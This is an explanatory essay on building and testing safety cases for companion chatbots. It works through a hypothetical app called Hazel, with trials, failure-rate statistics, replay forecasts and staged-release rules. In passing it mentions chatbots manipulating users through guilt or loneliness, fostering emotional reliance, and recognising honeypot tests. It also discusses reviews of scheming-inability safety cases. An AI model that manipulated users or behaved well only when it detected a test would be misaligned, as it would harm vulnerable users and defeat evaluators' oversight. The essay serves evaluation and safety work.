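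The framework's categories also need changing. They include bribery, blackmail and even sound arguments if the AI uses them to pursue its own goals, but they leave out harm that serves no such goal. A companion chatbot's safety case should define manipulation by its effect on the user's ability to reason, and treat emotional reliance as a separate hazard.

The risk limit has to change too. One in a million per year is the chance of a single event at a single company. If each of a companion app's million users faced that risk, the app would harm about one of them a year. So the developer has to specify whether its limit applies to each user, each conversation or the whole service.

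A developer would struggle to claim that a companion chatbot built on a leading model is unable to manipulate users, since such models have out-persuaded champion debaters and professional fundraisers. It would also struggle to argue that the chatbot doesn't understand feelings if it advertises that the chatbot does. The developer can make narrower claims about what the product has the means to do, for example that the software used to sell upgrades has no access to information about the user's mood. An auditor can confirm this by inspecting the code.

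Control depends on detecting distress and reliance. Even a good distress detector misses some people and raises many false alarms, and reliance is harder to detect because no single message marks its start. Some safeguards that suit an office don't suit a companion chatbot. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest removing personal details from the system's memory, but those details are part of what a companion's customers pay for. An employer can also train its staff to resist manipulation, but a developer is unlikely to be able to train its customers.

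The requirement about susceptible people is the hardest to meet. Researchers cannot ethically run such a test on people in a manic episode, so the control argument will have to rely on simulated users in their place, and the developer should state this in the safety case.

A honeypot for a companion might involve a simulated user who says she is lonely and about to cancel her subscription. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour proves little. The developer has better evidence of trustworthiness in its own decisions, such as what training rewarded and whether staff bonuses depend on how long users stay. In hypothetical safety cases about sabotage published in 2024, Anthropic says developers should generally not train a model against the measurements that its safety case will need. A companion's developer should therefore keep its honeypots out of training.

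### A hypothetical case for an adult companion app

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example simple enough to copy. The top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The paper specifies the pump, defines routine use, and takes "adequately safe" to mean that every hazard has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. Each hazard (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection) has its own sub-claim.

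The case below has the same structure, but it uses invented figures and an invented app called Hazel. The case's top claim is that Hazel 2.0 is acceptably safe for adults in Britain who use it for company, by text or voice and with memory on, for up to two hours a day. The risk limit is that Hazel causes serious harm to no more than one user in 10,000 per year. Serious harm means death, a hospital stay, or the loss of a job, a home or savings.

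| Hazard | Sub-claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled suicidal crisis | Hazel mishandles no more than 2% of crises, including those that users only hint at. | Long simulated conversations by text and voice, on new accounts and on accounts with months of memories; clinicians check a random sample |
| Reinforced delusion | Hazel confirms a delusion in no more than 2% of conversations where a user expresses one. | Matched pairs of simulated users, with and without a delusion; replayed transcripts from real users |
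| Emotional reliance | After three months, users spend at most one hour a week less with other people than similar adults without the app. | A randomised trial |
| Manipulation of beliefs or spending | Hazel uses guilt, fear or loneliness in fewer than 1 in 1,000 goodbyes, cancellations and sales offers. | Simulated conversations of each kind; inspection of the sales software; records of what training rewarded |
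| Misread emotion | Hazel misses no more than 1 in 10 distressed speakers in any accent or age group. | Voice recordings of real people, with their own reports of how they felt |

The developer allots half of the risk limit, or 5 users in 100,000, to suicidal crises. It estimates that 1% of users will have a crisis in a given year, that Hazel will mishandle 2% of those crises, and that a quarter of the mishandled ones will end in serious harm that a good reply would have prevented:

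0.01 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.00005

The other half of the limit covers delusions and manipulation. Emotional reliance has a separate limit because it tends to harm more people, but less severely. Misread emotion also has its own limit because it causes harm mainly by making the other hazards worse.

The sub-claims on crises and delusions are mostly control arguments. The sub-claim on manipulation combines a trustworthiness argument with a narrow inability argument about the sales software. The sub-claim on reliance fits none of these three types, because the trial measures the outcome directly.

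The case depends on several assumptions:

- Every user is an adult.
- The supplier of the underlying model does not change it.
- Few people use Hazel for more than two hours a day.
- The people in the trial are similar enough to Hazel's customers.
- Hazel fails about as often with real users as with simulated ones.

Somebody has to check after launch that these assumptions still hold. One named executive, whom Feakins and colleagues would call the risk owner, decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

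The case expires after six months, or sooner if an assumption fails. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers state how long a case is valid and what would invalidate it. It reviews Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. One concern was that DeepMind would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Hazel's developer has a similar problem, because customers will want the next version to be warmer and remember more.

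The strongest defeater is that three of Hazel's safeguards depend on the same distress detector. It triggers the offer of a crisis line, more cautious replies to delusions, and suggestions to call a friend. If it misses people who speak in a flat voice, all three fail for the same users, even though the sub-claims treat the hazards separately.

The developer can answer this by repeating the crisis tests with the detector switched off. Suppose the detector misses one distressed user in ten. If Hazel mishandles 10% of crises without the detector, the missed users add 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate, which leaves 1 point of the 2% limit for failures among detected users. If Hazel mishandles 40% without it, the missed users add 4 points, which alone exceeds the limit.

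### When the sub-claim on reliance fails

To test for emotional reliance, the developer randomly assigns 1,500 adults to five groups of 300. One group goes without the app, and each of the others gets a different version. The developer decides in advance that a version passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for lost time with other people is below one hour a week.

| Version of Hazel | Weekly hours with other people lost, compared with no app | 95% confidence interval | Result |
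|---|---|---|---|
| Text, memory off | 0.1 | −0.4 to 0.6 | Pass |
| Text, memory on | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 | Pass |
| Voice, memory off | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | Pass |
| Voice, memory on | 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 | Fail |

The top claim covers voice with memory, so it fails too, regardless of how well Hazel did on the other hazards. The developer can now restrict a feature, exclude a group of users or delay the release.

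Restricting a feature would mean switching off Hazel's memory during voice calls. The trial has already tested that version, so the developer has evidence that it stays within the limit on reliance. But if a user mentioned suicide by text, Hazel would have no access to that message during a voice call the next day. The developer would have to repeat the crisis tests, or keep a short safety record that Hazel can use only for crisis support.

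If most of the lost company is among people who live alone, the developer could exclude them, but the pattern could be due to chance because only some of the 300 people in that trial group live alone. Customers may also lie about whether they live alone, or start living alone after they sign up. Exclusion works better when the developer can reliably identify the people at risk, and even then the developer needs a plan for existing users who would lose a companion they depend on.

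Delay helps only if the developer uses the time to change something. It could make the voice plainer or train Hazel to end conversations sooner, then run another three-month trial. If it repeated the trial on the same version until it got a pass, that pass could be due to chance.

The sensible choice here is to release text with memory, release voice without memory once it has passed the new crisis tests, and delay voice with memory. The developer would then have to rewrite the top claim to cover only the versions it is releasing.

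### Confirmation bias

The company that wants to launch Hazel also writes the argument for launching it. Hawkins summarises a concern from papers such as Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who start from the conclusion that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a case free of this bias.

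Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises but find this one credible. In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues warn that AI developers might choose test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. Hazel's developer could do this without being dishonest, for example by writing simulated users who describe their distress clearly because such conversations are easier to grade.

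Hawkins' remedy is to pause after each level of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong before adding the next. For Hazel, that would mean looking for flaws in the five sub-claims before collecting any evidence for them. Finding flaws this early makes the product easier to change, but the people looking for them may still be the ones who want to launch.

### Paper compliance

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had been declared safe in its safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's original manufacturers took four years to prepare the case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. They left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that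 destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint presentation, and few of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft knew that the case existed.

Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". He still considers safety cases invaluable, but wants them to be short, easy to understand, and written in-house with a major role for front-line staff. At a companion chatbot company, those staff would include the people who answer complaints and review crisis alerts. They may know that users panic when the app forgets their name, a reaction that the personas in the test set may never show.

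He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The British government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, but the new name was among the four it rejected, according to the UK's Military Aviation Authority (2014). The name would probably have changed little by itself. A more practical rule for Hazel would be that the app cannot launch until every hazard has either a tested safeguard or the risk owner's signed acceptance.

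### False precision

The estimate for Hazel of 5 users in 100,000 rests on three inputs that differ greatly in quality. The developer can use logs from an earlier version to estimate how often users have crises, and tests to estimate how often Hazel mishandles them. The assumption that a quarter of mishandled crises end in serious harm is little more than a guess. If the true share were half, suicidal crises alone would use up the whole risk limit. The developer should publish a range for each input and say which one matters most.

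More elaborate mathematics doesn't solve the problem. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, reviewed 12 methods of calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that nine of them can give implausible answers. It concludes that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

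Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues rated DeepMind's evidence in words instead, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. Two members of the team found that the exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, though the ratings themselves were not directly useful.

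### A team paid to refute the case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues began their review by trying to show that the system was unsafe. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "the model" included long-term memory and tools. A safety case for a companion chatbot with the same gaps would be nearly useless, because memory can change how the product affects people.

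They also disputed a central premise, that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Their counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. The review may be harsher than DeepMind's paper deserved, because the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release.

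Hazel's developer could hire a similar team and add clinicians and former users of companion apps. The developer would still write the case in-house, as Haddon-Cave advises, and the outsiders would only look for faults in it. The team should receive a fixed fee, because a bonus for each fault would encourage a long list of trivial ones. Before reading the developer's own assessment, the team should write down which parts of the case it thinks are weakest, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. The developer should publish its answer to the most serious objection.

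Four person-months is too long for a company that updates its app every fortnight, so the team might review the full case once and then only the parts that an update affects. The review should also start early. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that if they had worked closely with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back at the start and asked for the missing information. Hazel's developer could show the team its top claim, assumptions and pass marks before recruiting 1,500 people for a trial, when adding a group or changing a limit is still easy.

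## Deciding when testing is complete

A team paid to refute a safety case can always think of another test, so Hazel's developer needs a rule for when to stop testing. It can choose from four rules.

| Testing stops when | What the developer then knows | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The team has run every planned test | Nobody cut the plan short or kept going until a good score turned up | Anything the plan left out |
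| New red-teaming finds no new kinds of failure | These testers, using these methods, have run out of discoveries | How often the known failures happen, and what other testers would find |
| The estimated failure rate is below a limit | Failures are probably rare in conversations like those in the test | Whether real conversations are like them, and how much harm each failure does |
| An accountable person accepts the residual risk | Who answers for the decision | Whether the risk really is small |

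OpenAI ran its usual checks on the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and none of them measured sycophancy. A person has to approve each release because test results can't determine how much harm is acceptable. That approval adds no evidence that the system is safe, and the person who gives it is rarely the one who would be harmed. The developer should therefore complete the test plan, look for new kinds of failure and meet its limit before asking the risk owner to decide.

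### What 3,000 clean conversations prove

Suppose Hazel gets through n independent test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which means 1,000 failures in a million such conversations.

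Small tests can rule out common failures but prove very little about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. But a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, about 59% of the time. One that fails half as often would pass about 77% of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish the two.

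Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, argues that making a test better at telling safe models from unsafe ones takes less effort than making it longer. Suppose a red-team campaign elicits harmful behavior from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One campaign that elicits none is then as informative as about 4,400 of those ordinary prompts. The percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure its own on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

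Test conversations are rarely independent. A tester can also reach 3,000 by running 100 personas 30 times each, but if Hazel handles a persona well once, it will probably do so again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of conversations by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per persona and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same persona. With 30 runs and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 3,000 conversations are then worth about 441 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 0.7%.

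Running each persona more times adds little information. At that correlation, 100 personas are equivalent to at most 500 independent conversations, no matter how many times each is run, while 1,000 personas run three times each are equivalent to about 2,140. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because the estimate depends on whether failures cluster within personas. The developer should estimate it from an earlier version that did fail.

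A grader that misses failures loosens the bound further. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a language-model grader for AI agents that carry out transactions caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. The table shows the bound that 3,000 clean conversations give under different conditions. The corrections are approximate.

| Test | Worth in independent conversations | Upper bound | Possible failures in a million |
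|---|---|---|---|
| Independent conversations, perfect grader | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100 personas, 30 runs each, perfect grader | 441 | 0.7% | 6,800 |
| The same, with a grader that misses 20% of failures | 353 | 0.85% | 8,500 |
| The same, with a grader that misses 80% | 88 | 3.4% | 34,000 |

When the grader does report failures, some of them may be false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction for both kinds of error:

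true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader catches 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of acceptable replies (its specificity), a reported failure rate of 3% implies a true rate of about 2.5%. The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from conversations that people have also graded. *Catching One in Five* points out that if the grader reports no failures, no reweighting of zero can recover the true rate. Clinicians therefore need to read a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed.

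The developer also has to decide in advance what to do if a failure occurs. With one failure in n conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so bringing it down to 0.1% would take about 4,740 conversations in total. If the developer instead planned to run another 1,740 after a single failure and pass Hazel if there were no more, a chatbot that fails exactly 0.1% of the time would pass the test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that figure.

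### Serious events are too rare for most trials

Human trials have the same trouble with events such as hospital admissions. Suppose 0.1% of people have one during the trial without Hazel, and the developer wants to know whether Hazel doubles the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, with the usual 5% two-sided test, the number of people in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 23,500

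That makes 47,000 people in all, more than 20 times as many as in the largest of the four-week trials. In a trial with 300 people per group, the most likely result is no event in either group, whether or not Hazel is dangerous.

The developer could instead measure a more common warning sign. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 people per group. But the sign has to predict the serious event among the people who will use the product, a condition Kaur takes from medical research. Three nights without sleep might be a reasonable sign of approaching mania, but low satisfaction with the app probably isn't, because a manic user may love the app.

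### When testers stop finding new kinds of failure

Red-teamers can calculate when more testing would add little, rather than rely on a feeling that they have finished because they have found nothing new for a week. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), AI psychotherapists talked with simulated patients, and the researchers treated a measure as "saturated" once adding patients barely narrowed its confidence interval. This took about 10 patients on average and 23 at most.

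However, some of the measures counted crises that never happened, and these saturated after a single patient. Each AI psychotherapist saw 30 patients, and if none of them had a particular crisis, its true rate could still be nearly 10%. Saturation shows that an average has stabilized, which is useful for comparing products, but it is a bad reason to stop looking for rare crises.

Ecologists have a better method, because they often have to guess how many species they have missed. If many of the species in a sample appear only once, there are probably others that the sample missed. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, makes this exact. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives the formula. For chatbot failures it becomes:

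chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of conversations

*STADS* (2018) applied the idea to software testing, with types of program behaviour in place of species. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 random conversations with Hazel reveal 14 kinds of failure, six of them only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is 6/2,000, or 0.3%, so the developer should expect to run about 330 more conversations before finding one. If it releases Hazel now, it should expect about 3,000 of the first million conversations to contain a kind of failure that testing did not find.

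The result depends on how testers sort the failures. They could count guilt at a goodbye, guilt over a cancelled subscription and guilt about seeing friends as three kinds of failure seen once each, or as one kind seen three times. Counting them as one kind removes all three from the numerator and makes Hazel's testing look closer to complete. Testers should therefore agree on the categories before they start, with help from clinicians, because two failures that look alike to an engineer may need different remedies.

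The basic estimate also assumes that the developer fixed the number of conversations beforehand. If the developer instead recalculates the estimate every evening and stops at the first low figure, that figure may be low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. After each conversation, the algorithm records whether a new kind of failure appeared and recalculates the bound. The developer may stop once the bound falls below a limit chosen in advance.

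Li and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on records of coding agents, where it gave a tighter bound than a Good-Turing estimate corrected for repeated looks at the data. The method should also work for companion chatbots if its assumptions hold. The simplest version requires conversations drawn at random from those the product will have after release, and a reliable judgement of whether each contains a new kind of failure. Extensions allow a different mix of conversations, if the developer knows how the mix differs, and let a cheap grader do some of the labelling.

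Red-teamers deliberately look for failures, so their conversations aren't a random sample and the developer can't simply add them to the count. The bound also doesn't account for severity, since an unseen failure with a 0.1% chance could be an awkward joke or a missed suicide threat.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Sending a prompt many times can reveal failures that a single attempt would miss. A prompt that gets a safe reply once may still get a harmful one in every 500 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used such probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale. They found that the failure probability of the worst prompt in a set rises predictably as the set grows.

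Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 crisis prompts draws a harmful reply 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The natural logarithm of the probability has moved from −6.9 to −4.6, a third of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts moves it a third of the remaining distance, the worst of 10,000 prompts will draw a harmful reply 4.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13% of the time.

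Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is impressive for something nobody had observed, but if the forecast is 1%, the true figure could still be 0.1% or 10%. Such a forecast can give a developer reason to investigate, but it can't show that Hazel mishandles fewer than 2% of crises.

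The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. It also fits its line to only the ten worst prompts, so a few unusual ones can skew the forecast. Evaluators should check that the same pattern appears in long conversations about distress before relying on the method there.

Small risks also add up when no single prompt stands out. If each of 10,000 conversations has a 0.01% chance of ending in a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

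*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model produces rare behaviour. A program sends a batch of prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts and repeats the process. If it keeps the top tenth three times, it has reached behaviour that one in 1,000 of the original prompts would produce. The researchers needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models write extremely long replies.

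The test prompts, however, are strings of text that a mathematical procedure assembles from another model's vocabulary, and they don't resemble what a lonely user would write. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. A developer could use the method to compare two versions of a model if it had a severity score that rose gradually from a slightly clingy reply to a manipulative one.

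### Replaying real conversations on an unreleased model

A developer with an existing product can make its tests more realistic by using real conversations. OpenAI takes a conversation with its current model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to users, so OpenAI can find out how well the test predicted its behaviour.

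In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of ten or more.

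Replay also makes tests much harder for a model to detect. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real ones it misclassified. It detected nearly all of the conventional tests, but these were mostly about coding, maths and scheming rather than distress.

On the hazards that matter most for a companion chatbot, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were poor:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
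|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

OpenAI forecast a rate of emotional reliance slightly below the previous model's, but the actual rate was three times the forecast. For all three hazards, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a better prediction. Replay did better in categories that matter less for companions. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8.

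OpenAI reports as a headline result that replay predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes. That count covers nine categories of disallowed content, which do not include emotional reliance or mental health. OpenAI also calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered. Williams and colleagues explain that they revised these forecasts six weeks after the first registration, when the model was already in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The revised forecasts are still a fair test of the method, though not quite forecasts made before release.

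Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the replay software and the real product, which they expect to fix. Replay may also measure reliance poorly, because it changes only one reply and the rest of the conversation comes from the old model. If GPT-5.4 builds closeness over 20 replies, replaying one of them could miss it. However, OpenAI reports that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

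OpenAI estimates that replay cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Replay is even less sensitive when used to search for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and calculated that it could miss a new kind that occurs in up to 1 in 35,000 conversations.

OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders, such as auditors and start-ups, usually can't get real conversations because they are private. Using WildChat instead, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is good enough for a rough independent check of a general assistant. But a new companion app has no past conversations to replay, and replaying conversations held without memory can't show the effects of adding it.

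### The dispute over learning from users

Developers who favour gradual release can point to all these limits. Some failures are too rare for any practical test to catch, and others depend on how real people respond. The rise in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4 appeared only when researchers measured the model in use. Jones and colleagues add that monitoring avoids some weaknesses of their forecasts, because the developer can keep updating the forecast with what users send and estimate how much longer deployment can continue at low risk. Delaying release can also do harm, since a good companion might have helped someone who now has nobody to talk to.

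Critics object that users bear the risk. People in medical trials agree to take part, and a monitoring board can recommend stopping riskier trials. A customer whose app updates overnight has neither protection and may not know it has changed. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen gave the FDA's advisers a similar warning. Monitoring is also weakest for slow harms such as emotional reliance, which transcripts alone can't reveal.

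Much of this dispute depends on whether a developer can notice a harm and stop it before it becomes serious. It probably can with pushy sales messages, because they show up in transcripts within days and customers can get refunds. A suicidal crisis may leave no time to correct anything, so the evidence on crises has to be strong before release. Reliance falls between these two cases. A developer that wants to learn about it from users should at least ask them regularly how they are.

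Some critics hold that no current test could justify companion chatbots for children. Common Sense Media comes close to this position in advising that nobody under 18 use them. The practical limits of testing support this view. A trial would need tens of thousands of children to detect a doubling of a rare, serious event, and effects on how children learn to make friends might take years to appear.

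A developer could answer that hardly any product for children has met such a standard, and that teenagers will talk to general assistants anyway. That is a good reason to test general assistants on teenagers' conversations, but a weak reason to offer teenagers a product whose purpose is to form an attachment, since a developer can choose not to sell one.

### What a staged release needs

Staged release addresses some of the critics' objections if the first users are adults who know that the version is new and have agreed to closer monitoring. Hazel's developer might start with 5,000 of them. If a serious harm affects one user in 1,000, that group is almost certain to include at least one case. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is only about 39%, so a first month without serious harm would justify expanding to a second stage of perhaps 50,000 people, but not to everyone.

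The developer also needs a comparison group. Choosing at random who gets the new version first would provide one with almost no extra work, because everyone else stays on the old version.

Before the first user joins, the developer should fix the indicators and the result that ends the release. These limits are invented:

| Indicator | Action |
|---|---|
| Crises mishandled, as judged by clinicians | Withdraw if there are four or more in a week |
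| Replies that encourage reliance | Withdraw if the rate is more than twice the forecast for two weeks running |
| Time spent with other people, from a monthly survey | Withdraw if users lose over an hour a week compared with the old version |
| A death or hospital stay that may involve Hazel | Stop new sign-ups after one case until outside clinicians have reviewed it |

The developer can calculate how often a version would reach such a limit. If 1% of users have a crisis each week, clinicians will have about 50 conversations to read. A version that mishandles 2% of crises, the most the safety case allows, would reach four failures in about 2% of weeks. A version that mishandles 10% would do so in about 75% of weeks and would almost certainly trigger the rule within a month. Clinicians should also read some ordinary conversations, because the crises that Hazel's detector missed won't be among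 the 50.

The limit on reliance would have caught a change as large as the one in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues took their measurements over two weeks in March but, to keep the test fair, did not open the results until late April. A team running a live release has to check its results every week.

The rule should name someone outside the product team who can withdraw the version without asking permission. Otherwise a manager who sees five mishandled crises may decide that two of them were debatable. A false alarm delays the company by a few weeks, which is usually less harmful than missing a real problem.

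Developers also need to test withdrawing a release. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day because it still had one. Hazel's developer must keep the old version running and make sure that safety information from recent chats carries over to it. The developer must also prepare users for the change, since a companion that suddenly turns colder or forgets a name may distress the users whom the withdrawal should protect.

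### Changes that should reopen testing

Test results for one version of a product are no longer sufficient once the product changes in a way that could affect them. How much testing to repeat depends on the change.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New underlying model | Every sub-claim, and whether the grader still agrees with clinicians |
| Memory added or extended | Long conversations on accounts with a history, and the trial of emotional reliance |
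| New voice, or voice added to text | Recognition of distress across accents and ages, spoken crisis replies, and the reliance trial |
| New persona | Matched pairs with and without a delusion, and replies to goodbyes, declarations of love and cancellations |
| New user group | Personas, trials and limits for that group, and a separate safety case if it includes children |

California's law leaves developers to judge what counts as a substantial modification, and they will be tempted to call a change small. A developer should therefore decide what counts before it has a commercial reason to hurry. Replaying old conversations would be a quick way to check changes to wording or speed, but a poor way to check a new persona or user group, because the old conversations contain neither.

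Failure rates can also shift when the developer changes little or nothing. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between models. Changes in the system prompt and in what people talk about may each explain part of that. A companion that passed its tests in spring might face different conversations in December, when more of its users are alone for the holidays. Hazel's developer should therefore rerun its main tests on recent conversations every few months, even if the product hasn't changed.
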